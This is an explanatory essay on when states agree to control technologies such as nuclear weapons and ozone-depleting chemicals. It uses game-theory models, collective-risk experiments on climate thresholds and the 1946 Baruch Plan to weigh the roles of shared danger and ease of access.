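# When nations agree to control a technology: the roles of shared risk and ease of access

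## What is an agreement to control a technology, and why is one hard to reach?

A control agreement is an agreement between states to ban, cap or phase out a technology, or to restrict its spread or use. States have made them for weapons, from exploding bullets in 1868 to cluster munitions in 2008, and for industrial products that damage the environment. Some have worked well. Governments that joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987 have phased out 98% of the substances that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, according to *Lessons for COP30* from the environmental news site Earth.Org. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has also worked well. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of states with nuclear weapons could rise steeply within a decade. Today there are nine, as the political scientist Robert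 Trager points out in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022).

Cyber weapons and armed drones have spread without any comparable limit. By December 2021, governments had spent eight years at the United Nations in Geneva discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human operator. Trager reports that they had found almost no common ground and settled for ten more days of talks the next year.

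*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity onwards and concludes that states mostly compete in military technology without any agreement, formal or tacit. The question is therefore what was unusual about the technologies that states did manage to control.

### Kinds of agreement

Scharre and Lamberth sort weapons agreements by the stage they restrict: access to the underlying technology, production, the number a state may keep, or use in war. The other types are phase-outs, which are familiar from environmental law, and moratoriums, which run for a fixed time.

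| Kind | What states give up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Using the weapon in war, though they may still own it | The 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas |
| Ban on possession | Developing, making and stockpiling it | The 1997 treaty on antipersonnel land mines |
| Cap | Holding more than an agreed amount | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty on battleships |
| Limit on spread | Passing the technology on, or acquiring it if they lack it | The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty |
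| Phase-out | Making and consuming a product, by stages | The 1987 Montreal Protocol |
| Moratorium | Using or developing it for a set period | The 1899 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, for five years |

The form of an agreement affects how likely it is to succeed. In Scharre and Lamberth's survey, flat bans such as the one on blinding lasers have mostly held, while rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others broke down in wartime. In the early twentieth century, for example, states tried to limit the use of submarines and bombers, but abandoned the limits when they proved unworkable in battle. Complicated caps worked better between the United States and the Soviet Union, where only two governments had to agree and the rules covered peacetime arsenals.

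### What counts as success

Signatures are weak evidence that an agreement works. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, observes that a ban can hardly count as a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. States that do join may still not comply. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Syria, one of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections.

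Compliance sounds like a firmer test, and governments have a very good record of complying with treaties. The economist Scott Barrett calls that record exemplary in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, but he suggests that governments may sign only what they would gladly have done alone, or weaken the obligations until nobody has a reason to break them. A government can also break some of a treaty's terms while pledging to keep others. Russia stopped inspections under New START, a treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces, in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, yet both governments said they would stay within the caps.

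An agreement to control a technology succeeds if states behave differently from how they would have behaved without it. Scharre and Lamberth judge success by restraint in behaviour, so even an unwritten understanding can succeed, as when the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without a treaty on them. An agreement can also succeed even if some states break it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but Trager argues that the convention probably still reduced the role of biological weapons in world affairs, since only Syria has recently claimed to have them and no scientist could admit to working on them. However, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, and Trager concedes that certainty about this is impossible.

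Florian Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, uses two measures that are easier to apply, depth and scope. Depth is how binding and precise the rules are and how much institutional support they have. Scope is how much of the problem they cover. Rabitz also counts the cases in which states negotiated and failed, or never responded at all, because a sample of only signed treaties would be biased.

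### Free riding, and two games

Governments may fail to rid the world of a weapon even if all of them would prefer that nobody had it. Barrett traces the difficulty to sovereignty. No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, or hold it to one it has joined, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving. A state that defects, whether by breaking the agreement or by never joining, is free riding, because it avoids the burden of restraint and still enjoys much of the benefit of everyone else's. Other states can threaten to punish it, but punishment usually hurts those who impose it as well. As the temptation to defect grows, the penalty has to be harsher, which makes it harder to believe that anyone will carry it out.

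Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off than at the equilibrium if both chose differently. For example, two states, A and B, might each choose either to hold back from a weapon or to build it. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

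| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building, whether B holds back (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both build, and each ends with 2 instead of the 3 they would have had if both had held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side would gain by breaking it.

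The assurance game swaps each state's top two outcomes, so each prefers joint restraint to being the only one armed. Many political scientists call it the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together or chase rabbits alone.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, since a state that abandons it falls from 4 to 3. But joint building is also an equilibrium, because a state that holds back alone falls from 2 to 1. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If the ranks are treated as amounts, and A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A should therefore hold back if *p* is above one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster,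 worth −5 instead of 1, *p* has to be above seven eighths. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by building whatever the value of *p*.

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, treats this fear of exploitation as central to the subject. One of his examples is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely in either game when both sides gain more from joint restraint or lose more from a joint build-up, when each side gains less by cheating and loses less by being cheated, and when each has grounds to expect the other to cooperate.

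Officials sometimes rank outcomes like this. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author compared what would happen if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would, and favoured building.

Scholars disagree about which game real negotiations resemble. Some hold that most are coordination games, like the assurance game, and that free riding is therefore a minor worry. Barrett rejects this view for shared resources such as the ozone layer, but accepts that one treaty can combine a coordination game with a prisoner's dilemma. If members restrict trade with outsiders, each state wants to join once enough others have, even though supplying the shared benefit remains a prisoner's dilemma. The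 number of states also affects whether an agreement lasts. Two states that deal with each other indefinitely can sustain one by responding to cheating with cheating, but full cooperation may be impossible among three or more states that are free to renegotiate, as they are under real treaties.

R. Harrison Wagner went further in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, arguing that neither game is usually a good enough model of conflict between states with no government above them. Both leave out a good deal, including the haggling over terms and the chance that a new government will want something different. They are still useful for seeing why a common interest is not enough.

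### Shared danger and ease of access

Collective risk is the chance and size of a harm that would fall on all states, including those that did not cause it. Examples are a thinner ozone layer and the worldwide famine that Trager warns could follow even a limited nuclear war between smaller powers. High collective risk makes it less attractive for everyone to build the technology, and it can also make it less attractive to be the only builder. If the second effect is strong enough, each side prefers joint restraint to being the only builder, and a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes how this might work for warming: if a known threshold separates safety from catastrophe, a large emitter whose cuts are needed to stay below it has a selfish reason to make them, provided it is confident that enough others will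 make theirs.

A weapon can be repugnant without posing a collective risk. For example, states banned lasers meant to blind soldiers for life, although those lasers threatened nobody far from the battlefield.

Governments can act only on perceived risk, which is the collective risk as they judge it. Jervis argues that leaders respond to the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the real one, and that leaders who agree on the facts can still differ over how much they would give up for more security. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes states' acceptance of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to their strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. Without that belief, it argues, they might have refused to sacrifice the money and sovereignty that inspections required.

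Ease of access is how little money, material, skill and time a state or group needs to obtain the technology. A technology can be easy to obtain in one of these respects and hard in another. Most would-be owners can't get nuclear weapons because of the cost and because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. In biology, the barrier used to be skill, but the skill needed is becoming more common. Trager notes that Dutch researchers showed in 2012 how to make the deadly H5N1 flu virus far more contagious with fairly common laboratory techniques, and that some high schools now teach gene editing. Time matters because a project that takes years gives other states a chance to notice it and react.

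The number of suppliers determines whether a technology has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier that anyone who wants the technology needs. Companies that print DNA to order might serve as one. Most screen their customers and the sequences ordered, but the screening guidelines are voluntary, so a customer with bad intentions can go to a firm that ignores them.

Ease of access also varies within a technology and over time. Trager thinks that building swarms of autonomous weapons may take the resources of a large organisation, whereas the software spreads by copying. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a study from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how precision that is advanced today steadily becomes routine and more widely available. As that happens, any agreement has to include more parties. Scharre and Lamberth find that control is more feasible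 when only a few states can make a weapon, because only those few need to agree. Once small private groups can make it, a treaty among states can restrain them only if each government enforces it through its own laws and police.

This suggests the hypothesis that states are most likely to control a technology when they see it as a danger to all of them and when it is hard to get. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions, while most cyber weapons meet neither because they are easy to copy and usually aimed at a chosen target. However, Barrett found that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then requires the harshest penalties. This result complicates the part of the hypothesis about shared danger.

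### Rival explanations

The nuclear case fits other explanations just as well. Inspectors can monitor nuclear facilities, and the treaty let the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Telling these influences apart requires comparing the nuclear case with other technologies.

The need for verification, a way for parties to check that others keep an agreement, may be one reason agreements are hard to reach. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme in violation of it until defectors exposed the work. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. However, neither the 1899 ban on expanding bullets nor the Washington Naval Treaty had a formal verification system. The naval treaty perhaps lacked one because a battleship under construction is hard to hide.

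Scharre and Lamberth give most weight to military usefulness in explaining which weapons states agree to control. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet states have mostly given up chemical weapons, not nuclear ones. Trager writes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". If these explanations are complete, shared danger explains rather little.

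A technology's usefulness is separate from the cost of replacing it. CFCs were extremely useful, and a government deciding whether to give them up had to consider the cost of replacing them. Armies that renounced blinding lasers gave up little, because they could keep "dazzlers", which blind an enemy only temporarily.

A state can renounce a weapon more easily before its forces depend on it, but that is also when it knows least about what it is regulating. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War.

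## Does a greater shared risk make agreement more likely?

In theory, a greater shared risk makes agreement more likely, but it does so in steps and rarely removes the need for trust. A danger can be large enough to deter a government from racing ahead with a technology if its rival holds back, yet too small to make it hold back if its rival races. Such a government has reason to hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

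### Two states and one catastrophe

Suppose two rival states can each hold back from a technology or race to build it. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth *a*, and the state it leaves behind loses *d*. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also creates a chance of catastrophe, which is *p*₁ if one state races and *p*₂ if both do. In a catastrophe, each state would lose *L*, even if it had held back. The table shows one state's expected result, in which a 10% chance of losing 50 counts as a loss of 5.

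| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −*d* − *p*₁*L* |
| **Race** | *a* − *p*₁*L* | −*p*₂*L* |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back too and *a* − *p*₁*L* by racing. It does better by holding back when *p*₁*L* > *a*, that is, when the damage it can expect to do to itself by racing alone outweighs the advantage it gains. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium.

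If the rival races, holding back is better when −*d* − *p*₁*L* is greater than −*p*₂*L*, which simplifies to (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*L* > *d*. Only the extra danger counts, because the rival has already created the risk *p*₁ and a state cannot remove it by staying out. The state can only avoid adding to that risk, and it falls behind by doing so.

Now let *a* be 10, *d* be 20, *p*₁ be 10% and *p*₂ be 15%, and let the cost of a catastrophe vary.

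| Cost of catastrophe to each state (*L*) | Race while rival holds back | Hold back while rival races | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −25 | −7.5 | Both race |
| 150 | −5 | −35 | −22.5 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 500 | −40 | −70 | −75 | Both hold back |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and end up with −7.5 each, although both would get 0 if they held back. When the loss is 150, racing alone leaves a state below 0, so the game is an assurance game, in which each state does better by holding back if its rival does, but by racing if its rival races. When the loss is 500, each state does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other.

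Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium once *L* passes 100, and once *L* passes 400, a government does better by holding back even if its rival does not. Between those points the kind of game stays the same, but a growing danger still helps by reducing the trust each side needs. When *L* is 150, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 71% likely to do the same. When *L* is 300, anything above 20% is enough.

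A state never gains by holding back alone if one racer creates the whole risk. That could happen if the danger depends on whether anybody builds the technology, not on how many do. Then *p*₁ equals *p*₂, the left side of (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*L* > *d* is zero, and no value of *L* satisfies the condition. If both probabilities are 10% and a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000, a state that holds back alone can expect −1,020, and a state that joins the race can expect −1,000. The gap is the loss of 20 from falling behind, and it stays the same however large *L* is. The danger in this example is so great that a government should hold back if it sees even a 2% chance that its rival will. But a government that is certain its rival will race should race too.

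The opposite case is a danger that comes almost entirely from both sides racing. Suppose one racer creates a 1% risk of catastrophe, two create a 15% risk, and a catastrophe means a loss of 500. On average, a lone racer then gains 5 and the state it leaves behind loses 25, while two racers lose 75 each. Each state wants to be the only racer, but would rather give way than race a determined rival. Game theorists call this chicken. A large shared danger can therefore lead to one-sided restraint, or to a contest over who gives way, without leading to an agreement.

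All of these sums use the risk that governments perceive, and both governments have to perceive it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 150, and one government puts the chance of a lone racer causing it at 10% while the other puts it at 1%. The second government expects to gain 10 and lose 1.5 by racing alone, so it races. If the first government knows this, it does better by racing too.

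### Groups playing for cash

Researchers cannot rerun the nuclear age with a smaller danger to see whether states would have behaved differently, so economists, psychologists and biologists have asked small groups of people to play games for money. Many of their experiments build on one that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008.

Milinski and colleagues put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left, and the experimenters spent the money in it on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the account fell short, the players lost what they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

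A player who pays a fair share of €2 a round keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody in the group pays, a player who is lucky keeps €40.

| Chance of losing the rest | Expected payoff if nobody gives | Kept after a fair share, if the group succeeds | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups succeeded more often when the risk was higher, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that greater risk increases cooperation. At a 10% risk, even a perfectly united group would have done better to keep its money, so missing the target was not a failure. At 50%, groups had nothing to gain on average from cooperating. Only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear reason to cooperate, and half of them missed the target. The experiment therefore shows that people respond when a danger becomes worth avoiding,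 but not whether they cooperate more as the danger grows beyond that point.

Many of the groups that failed came close to the target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, point out that those players would have done better on average by investing nothing. For example, players in a group that collected €118 would each have had about €20.33 left. With a 90% chance of losing it, their expected payoff was about €2, half of what it would have been if nobody had given anything.

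Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributes the failures mainly to the ban on communication. Governments, by contrast, can negotiate. Suppose the six players sign a treaty to pay €20 each, and one then withdraws. The other five would do best to pay €84 in total, or €16.80 each. That leaves €36 for the outsider to pay, the most it would give to avoid the catastrophe. The five would keep €23.20 each and the outsider only €4, so nobody gains by withdrawing. This holds if the five can commit to stopping at €84 and the outsider believes them.

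*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in groups from different cultures. It found that messages worked by keeping the more cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind, and that they did not affect committed free riders.

But groups can also succeed without such messages. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% version at a public fair in Barcelona, with players aged 11 to 73 and the money going to plant trees. Every group reached €120. The players paid in more than their share in the early rounds and less once the target was safe, whereas the groups in the 2008 experiment had mostly fallen behind and tried to catch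 up. With the same risk and the same sums at stake, half the groups succeeded in 2008 and all of them did in Barcelona. Something other than the size of the risk must explain the difference, but neither experiment shows whether it was the players, the setting or the use of the money to plant trees.

The number of players matters too. Abou Chakra and Traulsen ran a computer simulation in which strategies that earned more in the game spread through a population. Nobody contributed until the risk passed a certain level, and that level was higher for larger groups. When the risk was high, the most successful players gave their fair share but waited until the second half of the game. A danger great enough to make two or three states act may therefore be too small to make twenty act, and even states that intend to do their part may wait.

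### A danger with a known edge

In these games the players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. Barrett's theory explains why that knowledge is so important. He had earlier found that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would bring the largest gains, but that finding assumes that harm grows smoothly as each country does less. Barrett asks what changes if there is a threshold beyond which every country suffers a sudden, catastrophic loss.

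In one of his examples, 20 identical countries must together cut emissions by 600 units, or 30 each, to stay safe. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so 30 units cost it 450. Every unit a country cuts also gives each of the 20 countries a benefit of 1 by slowing gradual warming.

Suppose all the other countries cut their 30 units. A country that drops out will still cut 1 unit for its own sake. It saves 449.5 in costs and loses 29 in benefits, a net gain of 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost it more than 420.5, it does better by staying in. The others are in the same position, so safety is an equilibrium. There are other equilibria, because a country that expects the rest to do too little has no reason to make a large cut by itself. But every country prefers safety, and a treaty can specify what each should do and what it can expect of the others.

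Barrett finds that a known threshold can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. A country that does less than its share brings the full loss on itself and everyone else, so no court or coalition has to punish it.

The danger has to be very large before it leads countries to cooperate. The 20 countries would be better off as a group if they averted any catastrophe in which each would lose more than 50. But if each would lose between 50 and 420.5, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett finds that, with these numbers, no self-enforcing treaty can avert a catastrophe in that range, even if each country would lose 300, six times the level that justifies joint action.

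### When nobody knows where the edge is

If countries do not know where the threshold lies, a small shortfall no longer makes disaster certain, only slightly more likely. Barrett shows that this uncertainty can make countries want larger joint cuts, for safety, yet lead each of them to cut less. He jokingly suggests a Doomsday Machine that would set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a set level. This would solve free riding because everyone would know where the threshold was.

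Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have the same effect. A country that expects to lose 500 on average has much the same reason to stay above a known threshold as a country that is sure to lose 500. Barrett's example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Everyone knew the date but not how much damage to expect. Even now, nobody knows whether the repairs averted a disaster or the fears were exaggerated.

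Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both kinds of uncertainty on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 in reserve, and could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought by anyone in the group paid each player 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change, so the results do not depend on what the students thought about it.

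When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of ten groups succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. The difference between eight and ten is not statistically significant, so uncertainty about the size of the loss probably had no effect.

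Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. No group made itself safe, and only one reduced its risk at all, from 100% to 93%. Players proposed an average target of 166 chips, but their groups contributed an average of only 77. When players knew the threshold, they proposed an average of 152 and their groups contributed 151. The players who didn't know the threshold understood the danger, and many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

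In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) ran the same game with different degrees of uncertainty about the threshold, to see how precisely players need to know it to cooperate. They predicted that players would buy one more chip only if it was worth more than its net cost. An expensive chip costs a player €1 and returns 5 cents, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With €15 at stake, that reduction is worth €1.50, so the chip is worth buying if the others do their part. If the range is 20 chips wide, one more chip is worth only 75 cents, and the player does better to leave it to someone else.

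| Threshold | Value of one more chip, which costs 95 cents net | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | The full €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

As the theory predicted, success disappeared between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The six groups that fell short when the range was 145 to 155 still had at least a 30% chance of escaping, and the difference between four successful groups and eight is not statistically significant. Later papers describe the 145 to 155 range as 10% uncertainty because it is a tenth as wide as the range from 100 to 200, but the players knew the threshold to within about 3%. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those of 2012,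 so the papers should probably not count as independent evidence on those points.

By the same arithmetic, a greater danger could make up for poor knowledge of the threshold. Players should buy the expensive chips as long as the loss, divided by the width of the range, exceeds 95 cents. With a loss of €15, the range can be at most about 16 chips wide. With a loss above €95, safety would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. In principle, then, a greater shared risk makes agreement more likely when the threshold is uncertain, but the risk may have to be several times greater. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15 in all their experiments, so they did not test this.

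### Later and larger experiments

Governments negotiate repeatedly, can watch one another for years, and may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried to reproduce these conditions with 240 people at an Australian university, in 40 groups of six. The rules resembled those of the 2008 experiment, with $40 for each player, ten rounds and a penalty of 90% of whatever the players had left. Players also made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

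Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty were told that it could be any amount from $0 to $240. Halfway through, ten of them received an unexpected warning that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten that it lay between $108 and $132. All the ranges centre on $120, so Hurlstone and colleagues compared how many groups paid in at least that much. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% did, compared with 30% of those that received no warning, 40% of those warned of the wider range and 70% of those warned of the narrower range.

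Only the gap between 90% and 30% is statistically significant. If knowing the threshold made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The rise from 30% to 70% means seven groups instead of three, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about 18% of the time. Hurlstone and colleagues think that more groups would have shown that the precise warning helps. This has some support, because groups that received the warning paid in significantly more during the second half of the game.

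Uncertainty did less harm here than in Magdeburg. If players had cared only about expected earnings, a whole group would have paid in about $11 in equilibrium. Groups that never received a warning paid in an average of $101, which gave them a 42% chance of avoiding the loss. Perhaps seeing others contribute round after round makes players more willing to keep contributing. Even so, players were reluctant to buy complete safety. After the precise warning, a group could have removed all risk by paying $132, which was $2 more per player than the $120 most groups aimed for, but only two groups in ten did so.

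Groups may also miss a known threshold if reaching it requires players to give up too much. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a newer experiment with 750 people recruited online. Players in groups of five each had 40 tokens, and the threshold was either 100 or 150 tokens. At 100, a player who gave a fair share kept 20 tokens, and all 25 groups that knew the threshold reached it. At 150, a player who gave a fair share kept only 10. That was still more than the 4 tokens each would have if nobody gave anything, but only 64% of the groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, 28% of groups reached 150.

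This fits the two-state model, in which the size of the danger matters only relative to what a state gives up by holding back. It also goes further than the model, because a third of the groups facing the demanding threshold missed it even though reaching it was an equilibrium. When an agreement demands a lot of everyone, players have more to lose by trusting someone who lets them down.

### From players to governments

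The success rates in these games are a poor guide to how often states will succeed. The typical experiment had ten groups in each condition, and one careless or stubborn player could make a group fail. The stakes were a few tens of euros or dollars. In Barcelona, all the decisions in a game took 82 seconds on average. Hurlstone and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to choose thresholds, endowments and ranges of uncertainty that match those of real climate negotiations.

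Cooperation is also easier in the games than in international politics, for several reasons. The organisers tell every player the size of the loss and the odds, whereas governments argue about both. In the games with ten rounds, everybody sees what everybody else has paid, so nobody can cheat in secret. Most importantly, a player who contributes while others do not loses only money, whereas a state that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps it may lose a war. In the two-state model, this means the experiments keep *d*, the term that makes lone restraint so hard, small. They are therefore a better guide to shared environmental problems than to arms races.

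States differ from one another more than most players in these games do. Vicens and colleagues also ran games in which players started with between €20 and €60. All the groups succeeded, but the poorest players gave up 71% of their money and the richest 47%. Inequality did more damage in earlier experiments that they review. In one, groups with unequal wealth reached the target less often until the players could tell one another what they intended to do. In another, cooperation declined when the rich players also faced less risk. A danger that threatens every state, but the powerful ones least, may therefore be a poor basis for an agreement.

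In other respects governments are better placed than the players, because they have experts and years to bargain, and can attach penalties to a treaty. It is unclear whether governments are more selfish. Players often gave much more than self-interest required, but a minister who did the same with public money would have to justify it to voters.

The reasoning about whether to contribute one more chip carries over best to governments, because it applies to anyone who weighs a cost against a risk. It suggests that governments will respond more to a danger that starts suddenly at a known point than to one that grows gradually or starts at an unknown point. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) reach a similar view through mathematical models in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* In those models, the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects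 whether cooperation is feasible at all.

Few dangerous technologies have a clear threshold for catastrophe. Nobody knows how many states can own nuclear weapons before one uses them. Each new owner probably raises the risk somewhat, so the problem is more like the game with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips than the one with a threshold of exactly 150. Negotiators can set a limit of their own, such as a complete ban, and everyone can see when a state openly breaks it. But breaking it does not set off a catastrophe, so the limit does not deter states as a natural threshold could. For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should not rely on fear of the danger alone. They recommend measures that make joining worthwhile in itself, such as restrictions on trade with countries that stay out.

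## When do governments come to see a technology as a shared danger?

Governments that agree a technology is dangerous may still disagree about where the danger comes from. Leaders have a reason to restrain a technology together if they think it threatens everyone, whoever holds it, but if they think it is dangerous mainly in a rival's hands, the same fear is a reason to build more of it. In nuclear diplomacy, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on any control of the bomb in 1946, the year after Hiroshima. In 1963 they took less than two weeks to agree to stop testing it in the atmosphere.

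### The Baruch Plan

The danger of atomic weapons was obvious in 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a widespread belief at the time that any future major war would be atomic and would kill millions. Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, campaigned for international control. Governments had just come through a catastrophic war and were founding the United Nations, so they seriously considered schemes that would normally have seemed naive. In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful.

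The American proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Its technical advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors could never keep watch over rival national nuclear industries. They proposed instead that a UN Atomic Development Authority should own all the uranium and do all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. States could still run power stations on fuel treated to make it useless for bombs, which the advisers wrongly believed was possible.

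President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be anyone's "messenger boy", and he changed it. The original report had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Baruch insisted that punishment for violations be certain and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. He also left mining and refining to private companies. He presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a different plan.

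| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | The UN authority, which also owns the mines | The UN authority, but private firms mine and refine | Nobody may make bombs, and states keep their own industries |
| First step | States begin to disclose their facilities, in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
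| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end | At the end | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Left to each state's own laws, and the veto stays |

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Until then it could keep making bombs, while the Soviet Union revealed its uranium and its laboratories. If the United States then withdrew, it would keep both its arsenal and what it had learned. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before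 deciding whether to continue the game.

The order of steps Gromyko proposed was just as lopsided. The United States would have destroyed its bombs almost at once, with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own, and with too few soldiers left in Europe to stop a Soviet invasion. Both plans would have left one side badly exposed if the other had defected halfway, which is the loss *d* in the two-state model.

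The public argument was mostly about the veto, which mattered much less. Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they thought necessary, including by going to war, regardless of what the Security Council decided.

At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The talks continued until November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*), by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

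### Why fear was not enough in 1946

The officials who made the decisions feared the bomb less than the public did. Many in Washington expected the American monopoly to last for years, which made the bomb look more like an advantage than a shared danger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. He told Congress that if there were to be atomic weapons, America must have "the best, the biggest and the most".

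Two of the government's senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had made a better estimate in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Groves could dismiss such warnings because his own forecast rested partly on secret information that few people knew well enough to contradict him. The United States and its allies were secretly buying up uranium, and he believed that they controlled 97% of the world's output. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves's influence.

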